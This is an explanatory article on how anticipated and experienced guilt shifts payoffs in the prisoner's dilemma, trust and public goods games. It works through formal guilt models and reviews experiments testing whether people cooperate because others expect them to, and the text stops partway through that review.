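# How guilt adds an emotional cost to defection and promotes cooperation in social dilemmas

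## Social dilemmas and the emotion of guilt

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does so than if everyone cooperates. Fishing crews that share a stock of cod face one, and so do flatmates who share a kitchen. Cooperating means acting in the joint interest, while defecting means serving oneself at the others' expense. Most explanations of cooperation rely on how others might respond to a defection, such as by retaliating, telling other people or calling the police. But someone who expects to feel guilty after defecting has a reason not to defect even when nobody else will be able to respond.

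### The prisoner's dilemma and other games

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave the game its name, with a story about two arrested gang members who can each go free by testifying against the other. Take a version with points in place of prison terms. Two players choose at the same moment, once only, and never meet again. One player's points look like this:

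| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff (S), which goes to a cooperator whose partner defects.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does. The other player can reason in the same way, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce the same result. To stop a purely self-interested player from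 defecting in this game, something has to outweigh a gain of 2 points against a cooperator, or 1 against a defector.

Real players do not behave quite as this reasoning predicts. When the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams played a hundred rounds for Flood and Dresher, they often cooperated. But cooperation over many rounds can be self-interested, since a player who defects in one round may be punished in the next. A single round with a stranger removes that motive, so it is a better setting for studying guilt.

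Much of the evidence comes from three other games, including the trust game and the public goods game. In the trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back. Defecting means keeping the money. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. Defecting means taking a share without contributing. Suppose four players have 10 points each and the pot doubles. Everyone finishes with 20 points if all contribute everything and with 10 if nobody contributes, but if only one player defects and the other three contribute everything, the defector finishes with 25.

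The dictator game measures generosity and is not really a social dilemma. One player divides a sum of money with another who has no say, and the nearest thing to defecting is keeping all of it. The split does not change the total, so selfishness wastes nothing, and because the recipient makes no choice, there is no mutual cooperation to lose. The game suits research on guilt because it leaves almost no room for strategy, but a finding that guilty dictators give more does not show whether the same people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

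### What guilt is

Guilt is an unpleasant emotion that typically follows harming someone else, whether by accident or on purpose. In *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, a review of research on young children, Nikolić and Hepach (2026) define guilt as combining concern for the person harmed with a wish to put things right.

Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton (1994), in *Guilt*, argued that guilt is essentially social and happens between people as much as inside them. Ent and Baumeister (2016), in *The Functions of Guilt*, restate the view that guilt protects relationships and arises when people do, or think of doing, something that threatens one. This explains why people may feel guilty when they keep their jobs while colleagues lose theirs, or when they turn down a friend's romantic advances. They have done nothing wrong, but they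 may have caused resentment in someone who matters to them.

The same view makes it harder to use guilt to explain behavior in experimental games, where the players are usually strangers. In a 1995 study that Ent and Baumeister describe, participants wrote about a time when someone had made them feel guilty, or when they had made someone else feel guilty. Of more than 100 stories, one concerned guilt toward a stranger, and 93% involved a close relationship. The task probably exaggerates the pattern, because participants wrote only about guilt that one person had provoked in another, and people have little reason to make a stranger feel guilty. Still, the results suggest that people playing anonymously in a laboratory will feel weaker guilt than they do in their close relationships.

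#### Shame

Guilt and shame both involve judging oneself. In the psychologist June Tangney's account, which *When style meets strategy* (2026) summarizes, a guilty person thinks "I did something bad", while an ashamed person thinks "I am a bad person". Because it is much easier to avoid repeating a specific act than to mend a bad character, guilty people tend to apologize and make repairs, while ashamed people tend to withdraw or blame someone else. This difference matters a great deal for cooperation, because defectors who feel guilt tend to return to their partners rather than avoid them, as they would if they felt shame.

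Nikolić and Hepach note that an audience makes shame worse but has much less effect on guilt. Guilt is therefore a better candidate than shame for deterring people from defecting when nobody can see them.

Guilt and shame are hard to separate in practice. Choi (2024), in *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept*, asked 201 people to recall an event that had made them feel either guilty or ashamed, then rate both feelings on a ten-point scale. Average guilt ratings were nearly the same in both groups, at 6.24 for people recalling a guilty event and 6.09 for those recalling a shameful one. Shame ratings differed more, averaging 6.59 in the shame group and 5.64 in the guilt group. *The Moralizing Effect* (2023) points out that ordinary speakers also use the two words inconsistently. An experiment that asks people to remember something they feel guilty about is therefore likely to evoke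 a fair amount of shame as well, and both emotions may contribute to its results.

Not everyone accepts that guilt is useful and shame harmful. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* (2014) cites a conclusion from Tangney's own work with prisoners that only psychopaths have no capacity for shame. If so, shame also seems to have some connection with moral sensibility.

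#### Regret, sympathy and fear

The psychologists Marcel Zeelenberg and Seger Breugelmans start from the similarity between regret and guilt, which both follow bad outcomes for which one is responsible, and look for the difference in who suffers the harm. Guilt mostly concerns harm to other people, whereas one can regret a choice that hurt only oneself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector and gets 0 may well regret it but has nothing to feel guilty about. A player who defects on a cooperator and gets 5 has good reason to feel guilty but no financial reason for regret. Regret over lost points would push the exploited cooperator toward defecting next time, while guilt would push the defector toward cooperating.

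Sympathy and guilt can lead to the same helpful act, and one way to distinguish them is to vary who caused the harm. In an experiment that Nikolić and Hepach review, two- and three-year-olds either believed they had accidentally knocked down another person's block tower or watched an adult knock it down. The victim's loss was the same each time. Three-year-olds did more to repair the damage when they believed they had caused it, while two-year-olds showed no such difference. There was less repair in control conditions, where the child's or the adult's actions harmed nobody, than when the child was to blame. Sympathy alone would not explain the older children's behavior, because it does not depend on who was responsible.

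Fear of punishment also deters defection, which makes it the most important rival explanation for cooperation in a social dilemma. People who fear punishment worry about being caught by others, whereas guilt requires only that they know what they did. In a 2015 experiment, Ent and Baumeister put guilt in conflict with obedience to authority. While the experimenter was out of the room, participants rolled a die to decide whether another person would watch internet videos or proofread a page of statistics. Participants high in guilt-proneness, a stable tendency, measured by questionnaire, to feel guilty about one's wrongs, assigned the videos more often than chance would predict. At least some of them must have lied to the experimenter to spare the other person a dull task. Their guilt seems to have depended more on harming a person than on breaking a rule. This is relevant to defection, which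 usually harms someone but often breaks no explicit rule.

### Before and after the choice

Guilt can affect behavior at two times. Anticipated guilt is the guilt a person expects to feel if they defect, and it can stop them from defecting. Experienced guilt is what a person feels after doing wrong, and it can prompt an apology or some other repair. In a one-shot game, only anticipated guilt can change the choice, because experienced guilt comes after the choice and can affect only what the player does next.

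Experienced and anticipated guilt are connected through learning. Ent and Baumeister give the example of someone who flirts with a stranger in front of their partner, feels bad about it and apologizes. The next time they are tempted, remembering that feeling may be enough to stop them. On this account, emotion works largely as feedback. The person learns a rule of the form "if I do X, then I will feel guilty", which guides later choices without their having to feel guilty again. Ent and Baumeister therefore regard anticipated guilt as more valuable, since it prevents the damage that experienced guilt can only help to repair.

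People can be wrong about how guilty they will feel, though. In an unpublished study, Ent and Baumeister asked people how guilty they would feel if they failed to reach their personal goals over the coming weeks. A follow-up three weeks later showed that they had overestimated their guilt. This result may not carry over to social dilemmas, because missing a personal goal is different from cheating a partner. If it does, the guilt that deters people from defecting could be greater than the guilt they would feel afterward, and measuring defectors' guilt would understate the deterrent. Measuring anticipated guilt directly also has problems. As *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing* (2024) notes, researchers often use hypothetical situations, in which nobody has money at stake.

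### An emotional cost of defecting

The biologist Robert Trivers gave an early account of how guilt supports cooperation in his 1971 paper *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, where he asked how natural selection could favor helping non-relatives who might not help in return. He suggested that guilt evolved partly because it moves a cheater to make up for the misdeed and deal fairly afterward, which keeps a useful partner from ending the relationship. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) state the idea more generally, writing that guilt makes defection "less attractive".

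In their chapter on moral emotions in *The Moral Psychology Handbook* (2010), the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols stated that guilt promotes cooperation by adding "an emotional cost to defection", wording that Cimpeanu and colleagues adopt. A player who defects on a cooperator still collects 5 points, but values them less if they will feel bad about having them. If the feeling is bad enough, the player prefers 3 points with a clear conscience. Formal models subtract this emotional cost from the defector's payoff.

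Trivers's argument about repair depends mainly on experienced guilt and requires a relationship worth saving. Prinz and Nichols's version is a stronger claim and harder to establish, because the emotional cost can work through anticipation alone and so could in principle keep someone from defecting on a stranger they will never meet again.

Guilt can discourage defection even in an anonymous game that ends after one choice, where external sanctions are unavailable. Retaliation requires another round and a partner who knows what happened, reputation requires witnesses who talk, and the law requires a rule against the act, evidence, and someone willing to enforce it. Guilt requires only that defectors know what they have done and feel bad about it. It also does not depend on other people being present. Ent and Baumeister report a study that sampled people's feelings through the day and found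 that participants were no more likely to feel guilty during social interaction than when they were alone. They felt some guilt, usually mild, for about 13% of their waking time.

Internal and external sanctions are much harder to separate outside the laboratory. Someone tempted to cheat a business partner may expect both to feel guilty and to lose the partner. Since either expectation is a reason to be honest, an honest choice does not show which one mattered. Guilt can also have strategic uses. Cimpeanu and colleagues observe that visibly showing guilt may prevent punishment by others, because it signals that the wrongdoer accepts their judgment. They also acknowledge that internal sanctions can fail to sustain a norm over long periods, and that external ones may then be necessary.

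Another weakness of an internal sanction is that offenders judge their own conduct. People can reduce their guilt by making amends, but also by denying responsibility or blaming the victim. In a 1990 study that Ent and Baumeister cite, participants wrote one story about a time they had been wronged and another about a time they had wronged someone else. They tended to describe the offense as isolated, understandable and partly due to circumstances when they were the perpetrator, but not when they were the victim. A player who expects to have such an excuse will expect to feel less guilty, so guilt will do less to deter that player from defecting.

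## How guilt changes the payoffs of a game

Formal models subtract guilt from a player's material payoff, which is the points or money the player collects. The result is the player's utility, and players choose whatever gives them more of it.

Guilt's effect on cooperation depends on how strong it is and when it arises. Some models attach a cost to every defection. In others, defectors feel guilty only if their partner cooperated, or only if their partner expected better of them. These differences determine whether guilt can eliminate mutual defection or can only add mutual cooperation as a second possibility. In every version, people respond to the guilt they anticipate. As Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2019) point out in *Psychological Game Theory*, people who share money to avoid guilt never feel it.

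### A fixed cost for every defection

In the simplest model, a player loses a fixed amount of utility, γ, whenever they defect. It makes no difference what the other player does or expects. A player who feels this guilt faces the following values:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 − γ | 1 − γ |

Against a cooperator, cooperating gives more utility than defecting if γ is above 2. Against a defector, γ only has to be above 1, because defecting there gains only 1 point. Cooperation is therefore dominant when γ is above 2, meaning that it gives more utility whatever the other player does. If both players feel that much guilt, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, and neither player needs to trust the other or know how much guilt the other feels.

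Guilt also leaves the players who feel it open to exploitation. A player with a γ of 2.5 who knows the other will defect still cooperates, because cooperating yields 0 and defecting would yield −1.5 after subtracting guilt. The defector gets 5.

If γ is below 1, guilt makes defection less rewarding, but defection remains dominant, so players' choices don't change. If γ is between 1 and 2, each player's best reply is to do the opposite of the partner. For example, when γ is 1.5, defecting on a cooperator is worth 3.5, which beats the 3 from cooperating, but defecting on a defector is worth −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from cooperating. This structure is called the game of chicken. It has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and each player would prefer to be the defector.

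There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player is unsure what the other will do and is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. With these payoffs, each cooperates with probability γ − 1. When γ is 1.5, each cooperates half the time, so both cooperate only a quarter of the time. Moderate guilt therefore does not reliably produce mutual cooperation, even when both players feel it equally.

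The two thresholds come from the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, and the gain from defecting on a defector, P − S. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, labels these gains greed and fear. Greed is larger here, at 2 points against 1. The middle range changes if fear is larger, as when T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. With γ still at 1.5, defecting on a cooperator is worth 3.5 against 4 for cooperating, while defecting on a defector is worth 0.5 against 0. The best reply is to do the same as the partner, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The same amount of guilt can therefore make it best to match the partner's move or to do the opposite, depending on the payoffs.

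### Guilt only after exploiting a cooperator

People may not feel guilty about defecting on someone who has just defected on them. In *Communication and Guilt in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Miettinen and Suetens (2008) had 140 students in Jena play one anonymous prisoner's dilemma for money. Before playing, the students could send a non-binding message in favor of cooperating. Afterward, they learned what their partner had done and rated their guilt on a seven-point scale, scored from 0 to 6 in the analysis.

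Among the 40 defectors whose partner had also defected, the median guilt rating was 0. Another 30 had defected on a partner who cooperated, and their median was 2 if the pair had agreed to cooperate and 1 if they had not. These ratings are low, but anyone who expected to feel terrible had a good reason to cooperate, and so would not be among the defectors. The difference between the two groups is more informative than the size of the ratings, and it is evidence against the assumption that guilt lowers the payoff from every defection by the same amount.

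Suppose a player loses γ only after defecting on a cooperator. Defecting is still worth 5 − γ when the other player cooperates, but it is worth 1 when the other defects. If γ is above 2, cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation, but defection remains the best reply to defection however large γ is. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

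A player who feels enough guilt no longer gains by defecting on a cooperator, so their best choice depends on how likely they think the other is to cooperate. Let q be that probability. Cooperating gives 3q on average, and defecting gives q(5 − γ) + (1 − q), so cooperating is at least as good when q is 1/(γ − 1) or more. This threshold is 50% for a player with a γ of 3 and 25% for one with a γ of 5. If fewer than half of the people in a population feel any guilt, a player with a γ of 3 should defect on a randomly chosen partner, because people without guilt will defect.

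López-Pérez (2008), in *Aversion to norm-breaking*, gives a formal version for any number of players. Selfish people care only about their material payoff, while principled people who break a norm lose γ for each player who kept it. With two players and a norm of cooperating, a principled player loses γ after defecting on a cooperator and nothing if both defect, as above. López-Pérez interprets this loss mainly as shame, because it depends on how one's own conduct compares with other people's, but the payoffs are the same whether it is called shame or guilt.

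In larger groups, this kind of guilt makes cooperation fragile. In the public goods game from the previous section, four players have 10 points each and the pot doubles. A player who contributes 10 points gets only 5 of them back, so keeping them always gains 5. If the norm is to contribute everything and the other three do so, a defector loses 3γ to guilt, so a γ above 5/3 prevents defection. The threshold rises to 5/2 if only two others contribute and to 5 if only one does. A player whose γ is 2 will contribute alongside three contributors but not alongside two. One selfish member can therefore cause the others to stop contributing, even though all of them would feel guilty about letting down a fully cooperative group.

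### Dislike of being ahead

Economists had a model with much the same effect before they wrote about guilt in these terms. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes. In a two-player game, their utility is

own payoff − α × (how far behind they are) − β × (how far ahead they are).

Only one of the last two terms applies at a time, and neither applies if the payoffs are equal. The weight α measures the dislike of being behind, which many authors call envy, and β measures the dislike of being ahead, which Hashidate and others call guilt.

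In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more than the other only by defecting while the other cooperates. The defector then gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0, so the defector's utility is 5 − 5β. This is less than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, when β is above 0.4. Hashidate gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − S). When both players defect, their payoffs are equal and β has no effect, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A β of 0.6 has the same effect as a conditional γ of 3.

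Envy, however, makes cooperation harder. A cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 points and ends up 5 behind, which lowers their utility to −5α. If α and β are both 0.6, a player will cooperate only if they think their partner is at least 80% likely to cooperate, compared with 50% for someone with the same guilt and no envy. Someone who dislikes inequality in both directions may well defect to avoid being the only cooperator. Fehr and Schmidt show that in some public goods games, a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing, however much the others care about equality.

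A β of 0.4 is not extreme. Fehr and Schmidt explain that someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. Their model also gives a reason not to infer cooperation from generosity in the dictator game. It treats each extra dollar of the gap as equally unpleasant, and giving away a dollar in that game narrows the gap by two, so only someone with a β above 0.5 gives anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving up 2 points closes a gap of 5, so a β above 0.4 is enough for cooperation with a partner who is sure to cooperate. A person with a β of 0.45 would therefore keep everything as a dictator but cooperate with such a partner.

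Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, so β is never larger than α. They had survey-style evidence for this from people who ranked different divisions of money. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) provides less favorable evidence. It compares two simulated players, one with an α of 0.75 and a β of 0.25 and the other with the values reversed. The guiltier player, with the higher β, matched human choices better when it cared a lot about its own payoff and little about the other person's, as most participants were estimated to do. The difference matters for cooperation because only the higher β exceeds the threshold of 0.4. But the comparison used two values picked in advance, so it does not show what a typical person's β is.

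It is also doubtful whether β measures guilt at all. It applies to anyone who is ahead, including someone who got there by luck and has wronged nobody. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only way to get ahead is to exploit a cooperator, so behavior in the game can't distinguish guilt about the act from a dislike of unequal results. Either could explain why some people behave as if their β were above 0.4.

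### Guilt about letting someone down

A passenger who takes a taxi in a foreign city may tip whatever they think the driver expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use this example to introduce a kind of guilt that depends on another person's beliefs. Each dollar below the driver's expectation saves the passenger a dollar but adds some guilt. If the guilt outweighs the dollar saved, they tip the expected amount. A $2 tip can leave one passenger at ease and another feeling guilty if their drivers expected different amounts.

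Ordinary game theory assigns utility to outcomes alone, so it cannot represent guilt that depends on what players believe. Psychological game theory, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989, lets utility depend on beliefs too. Although this is more realistic, Fehr and Schmidt avoided the framework because they considered it much more difficult to apply.

*Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) defines simple guilt as the disutility of giving another player less than they expected. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to defect on Bob, who will cooperate. Calculating her guilt takes four steps.

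1. Find what Bob expected. If he thinks Ann will cooperate with probability τ, he expects 3 points with that probability and 0 otherwise, which averages 3τ.
2. Find the shortfall. If Ann defects, Bob gets 0, which is 3τ less than he expected.
3. Find the part that is due to Ann, by subtracting the smallest shortfall she could have caused. Cooperating would have given Bob 3 points and no shortfall, so the whole 3τ is due to her.
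4. Multiply by Ann's guilt sensitivity, θ, which is the utility she loses for each point by which she lets him down. Her guilt is 3θτ.

The third step keeps Ann from feeling guilty about losses she could not have prevented. Battigalli and Dufwenberg drop it in their later survey because it subtracts the same amount whatever Ann does, so it never changes which choice is best.

Defecting on Bob is worth 5 − 3θτ to Ann, and cooperating is worth 3, so she cooperates if θτ is at least 2/3. Ann cannot see τ, the probability Bob puts on her cooperating, so she has to rely on her second-order belief, which is her belief about Bob's belief. If her θ is 1, she cooperates only if she thinks that probability was at least 2/3. If her θ is 2, the threshold falls to 1/3. If she thinks Bob was certain she would defect, she defects and feels no guilt.

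When both players cooperate in equilibrium, each correctly expects the other to cooperate, so τ is 1 and the condition becomes θ(R − S) ≥ T − R. Defection gains the defector 2 points and loses the victim 3, so θ must be at least 2/3. A person who minds another's disappointed expectation at least two-thirds as much as their own loss will therefore not defect on a partner who fully trusts them.

### Why mutual defection survives

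Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved that if everyone moves at once and nothing depends on chance, every pure equilibrium of a game remains an equilibrium when the players feel simple guilt, however sensitive to it they are. A pure equilibrium is one in which nobody randomizes.

Guilt gives nobody a reason to leave an equilibrium of the original game. In equilibrium, all players know what the others will do, so each gets exactly the payoff they expect, and nobody is disappointed or feels guilty. A player who switched would earn no more money, because the original choices were already an equilibrium, and might disappoint someone.

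When two players in the prisoner's dilemma expect each other to defect and both do, each gets the 1 point they expected. If Ann surprised Bob by cooperating, he would get 5 points, but she would lose her point, and simple guilt includes no reward for pleasant surprises. She would therefore still defect, even with a θ of 1,000. A fixed cost for every defection would rule out mutual defection once γ exceeded 1, but simple guilt cannot, because defection doesn't disappoint a player who expects it.

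A more encouraging result holds for any game without chance moves. If everyone's θ is high enough, each efficient outcome has an equilibrium that produces it. An outcome is efficient if every other outcome leaves at least one player with less money. Once the players expect such an outcome, anyone who departs from it for their own gain takes money from someone who was counting on it. Guilt deters them if θ is greater than the ratio of their gain to the loss they cause, which is the 2/3 already calculated for mutual cooperation.

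But an efficient outcome can be unfair. If Ann cooperates and Bob defects, Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 5. This outcome is efficient because every other outcome gives Bob less. Suppose both of them expect it. Ann could gain a point by defecting, but Bob would then get 1 instead of 5, so her guilt would be 4θ. If θ is above 1/4, she will cooperate even though Bob exploits her. Bob feels no guilt, since Ann expected to get nothing. The formula gives this result because it counts any disappointed expectation, including one that the other person had no right to hold. Few people would call Ann's feeling guilt, and the result fits poorly with the ratings of the Jena students, who mostly felt no guilt after defecting on a defector.

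In *Simple guilt and cooperation* (2018; journal version 2021), Peeters and Vorsatz solved for the equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma in which players feel simple guilt. They confirmed that mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of guilt. Above a threshold level of guilt, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium as well.

With the payoffs used here, the mixed equilibrium is a tipping point. Suppose it is common knowledge that each player will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating gives 3p on average. Defecting gives

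p(5 − 3θp) + (1 − p)(1 − 4θp),

where the first part covers a partner who cooperates and the second a partner who defects. If θ is 1, the two choices are equally good when p is about 38%. If the shared expectation is higher than that, both players do better to cooperate, and if it is lower, both do better to defect. Raising θ to 2 brings the tipping point down to about 15%. A group of people who all feel strong guilt can still get stuck in mutual defection, but it takes less optimism to get them out.

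This also means that, counterintuitively, people with more guilt cooperate less often in the mixed equilibrium itself. In *Guilt and Participation*, Patel and Smith (2018) studied mixed equilibria in games where a group gets a public good only if enough members pay for it, and found that guilt can either raise or lower participation. When they reanalyzed data from earlier experiments, they estimated a positive but low guilt sensitivity.

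Both of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's results exclude chance, and one of their examples shows why. Ann chooses between a safe action that gives Bob $5 and a risky one that gives him $0 or $12 with equal probability. Her own payoff is the same either way. The risky action gives Bob more on average, $6. But if he expects Ann to take it, he expects $6, so getting nothing half the time lets him down by $3 on average. The safe action would let him down by only $1. If Ann feels any guilt at all, she therefore switches to the safe action, which leaves Bob worse off on average. People who want to avoid disappointing others may be too cautious on their behalf.

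These results assume equilibrium. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a paper on verifying psychological games, explains that equilibrium in such games requires beliefs to match what the players actually do. Two strangers who meet once have no obvious way to form correct beliefs about each other. If Ann wrongly thinks Bob is sure she will cooperate, she may cooperate even though he expects her to defect. So even when mutual defection remains an equilibrium, people who feel guilt may still cooperate. Expectations also matter in machine learning. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a guilt penalty can make cooperation the only pure equilibrium of a stag hunt, once the agents have come to expect enough from each other.

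Battigalli and Dufwenberg also assume that all players know how sensitive to guilt the others are, an assumption they call "clearly farfetched". In reality, Bob has to guess whether Ann's θ is above 2/3, and Ann has to guess what he guessed.

### When one player moves first

Old equilibria are guaranteed to survive only when the players move at the same time. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that one can disappear in a game of up to three moves. Ann moves first. If she stops, Bob gets $2 and she gets less than $3. If she continues, Bob can either continue or stop and get a small sum of at most $2. If he continues, Ann either takes $6 and leaves him with nothing, or shares and gets $3.

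Without guilt, Ann would grab at the last move. Bob would foresee this and stop, so Ann does best to stop at the start. Suppose instead that Ann feels simple guilt and that Bob began the game expecting his $2. If she reached the last move and grabbed, she would let him down by $2, and guilt would lower her payoff by 2θ. Grabbing earns her $3 more than sharing, so she shares if θ is above 3/2. Bob knows this and continues, so Ann does better to continue at the start, and the original equilibrium no longer holds. In a simultaneous game, Ann's guilt cannot influence what Bob does, because he has already chosen.

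Moving in turn also lets people reveal what they expect. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a trust game in which the first player should trust the second only if they think the second is at least 50% likely to share. A second player who has been trusted can therefore infer that the first player's expectation is at least that high, and will share if their guilt sensitivity, θ, is above 2. If the first player can follow this reasoning, they will trust the second.

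The same inference works in the prisoner's dilemma if Ann moves first and both players expect Bob to answer a defection with a defection. By defecting, Ann would be sure of 1 point. If she cooperates, she must expect at least 1 point, so she must think Bob will cooperate with a probability of at least 1/3. Bob therefore knows that defecting would let her down by at least 1 point and gain him 2, so he cooperates if his θ is above 2. This threshold is much higher than 2/3 because Bob relies only on the lowest expectation consistent with Ann's move. However, the argument does not need to assume that the players start out with optimistic beliefs, because Bob can infer Ann's optimism from her cooperation.

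### Guilt from blame

Simple guilt depends on the harm a player does, whether or not the victim finds out who did it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define guilt from blame, the disutility a player suffers when the victim infers that the player meant to let them down. This disutility depends on what the victim can work out after the game.

In the main example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide at the same moment whether to steal it. A lone thief gets $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Either way, Cleo is left with nothing and can see only that her money is gone. Suppose she expects both Ann and Bob to be honest.

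With simple guilt, a lone thief gains $2 and lets Cleo down by $2, so guilt subtracts 2θ from the thief's payoff. Ann and Bob both stay honest if θ is above 1. With guilt from blame, the amount subtracted depends on how strongly Cleo suspects the thief. Because she expected no theft, she considers a double theft far less likely than a single one. Her suspicions of Ann and Bob add up to 100%, so at least one of them gets no more than half. If she suspects both equally, guilt subtracts only θ from a thief's payoff, and θ must be at least 2 to prevent theft. If she is 80% sure the thief would be Ann, Bob gains by stealing unless his θ is at least 5.

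When θ is between 1 and 2, the money is safe with people who feel simple guilt but not with people who mind only being blamed. This range widens as the number of suspects grows. With ten suspects, at least one attracts no more than a tenth of the suspicion, and a θ below 10 would not deter that person from stealing.

Concern about blame can also lead people to do harm to look innocent. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Ann privately learns whether conditions are good or bad. She then chooses "out", which gives Bob $2, or "in", which gives him $8 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. Someone with simple guilt would choose "in" only when conditions are good. But if Ann is concerned about blame, there is an equilibrium in which she always chooses "in" and Bob expects her to. She leaves him with nothing in bad conditions because, if she chose "out", he might conclude that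 conditions were good and she had denied him $8.

Guilt from blame is also less effective in the three-move game, where stopping at once remains an equilibrium for Ann. If she continues when Bob expects her to stop, he blames her for exposing him to a loss, and he blames her equally whether she later grabs or shares. Guilt therefore gives her no reason to share, so Bob does better to stop than to continue.

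The prisoner's dilemma cannot separate a dislike of causing harm from a dislike of being blamed for it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that these two kinds of guilt produce the same pure-strategy equilibria in any two-player game with simultaneous moves and no chance events. If Bob cooperates and gets 0, he knows that Ann defected, because nothing else could have caused that payoff. To separate the two kinds, an experiment needs another player who could be responsible, a chance event, or a choice that stays hidden from the person harmed.

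### A laboratory test of the prisoner's dilemma with guilt

Peeters and Vorsatz tested their solution in a laboratory experiment using three prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. They asked participants what they thought the other player would do and what they thought the other player expected of them. In equilibrium, both beliefs should match what the players do, and therefore each other. The two beliefs were highly correlated, and participants with more optimistic beliefs were more likely to cooperate.

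In the journal version, they also estimated how much guilt best accounted for the choices, using a model in which people reason imperfectly about each other. The best fit had positive levels of guilt. Without guilt, the model attributed much more of the behavior to random error. Guilt is a reasonable explanation for why cooperation rose with optimism, since a purely selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whatever they believe.

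The results also fit explanations other than guilt about disappointing people. Under simple guilt, Ann's choice depends on what she thinks Bob expects of her (her second-order belief), while under a conditional γ or a dislike of being ahead, it depends on what she thinks Bob will do (her first-order belief). When these beliefs are positively correlated, all three models predict that optimists will cooperate more. The decision to cooperate could also shape the beliefs, since people who have already made it may assume that others expect it of them. To find out whether expectations cause cooperation, researchers have therefore had to change people's beliefs directly.

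## Whether people cooperate because others expect them to

People who think others expect a lot of them tend to give more. In 2000, Dufwenberg and the economist Uri Gneezy reported an experiment in which one player could either take a sum of money or leave it, in which case a second player divided a larger sum between the two of them. Second players gave more if they thought the first player expected more. Economists took such correlations as evidence of guilt aversion, a willingness to give up money to avoid feeling guilty, usually about disappointing someone.

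The best-known example is a trust game that Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg published in 2006. The first player can stay out, which gives each player $5, or go in. If the first player goes in, the second can keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die, which gives the first player $12 five times out of six. A first player who ends up with nothing cannot tell whether the second player kept the $14 or rolled and was unlucky. On average, second players who rolled thought first players expected 54% of people to roll, while those who kept the $14 thought first players expected 40% to.

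### The false-consensus objection

This correlation could arise even if expectations have no effect on behavior. Suppose Bob would return half of any money Ann entrusts to him, whatever she expects. When an experimenter asks him what she expects, he has little to go on except what he would do himself. He assumes that most people would return half and that Ann assumes so too, so he answers "half". Carl, who would keep everything, reasons in the same way and answers "nothing". Their answers match what they would return, although neither would behave differently if his belief changed.

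People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. The assumption can be reasonable, despite the name, because a person's own choice is some evidence of what similar people would choose. But because people make this assumption, researchers cannot show that second-order beliefs affect behavior just by asking people what those beliefs are. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged this problem when they published their results.

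### Showing people what their partners expect

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, avoided the problem by telling people what their partners expected. In the first of three experiments, 84 students in Stockholm guessed how much dictators would give, on average, out of 120 Swedish kronor (about $15). The closest guess won a prize, and the students did not know that anyone in the game would see their guesses. Each dictator then read their own recipient's guess, was told that the recipient had not known it would be shared, and divided the money in private behind a screen.

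The dictators read the recipients' guesses, so they did not have to infer the recipients' expectations from their own inclinations. The recipients had no reason to exaggerate their guesses in the hope of making a dictator feel guilty. If guilt aversion were common, dictators who read higher guesses should have given more.

The other two experiments used trust games with students in Bergen. In one, the first player could send 50 Norwegian kroner, which became 250, and the second player chose how much to return. The other repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's die game with larger amounts. Generosity was almost unrelated to the partner's guess in all three:

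| Game | Pairs analyzed | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.075 |
| Trust game | 88 | 0.085 |
| Trust game with a die | 44 | −0.071 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the die game, second players who rolled had seen an average guess of 42%, and those who did not roll had seen 46%, so the gap that Charness and Dufwenberg found did not appear.

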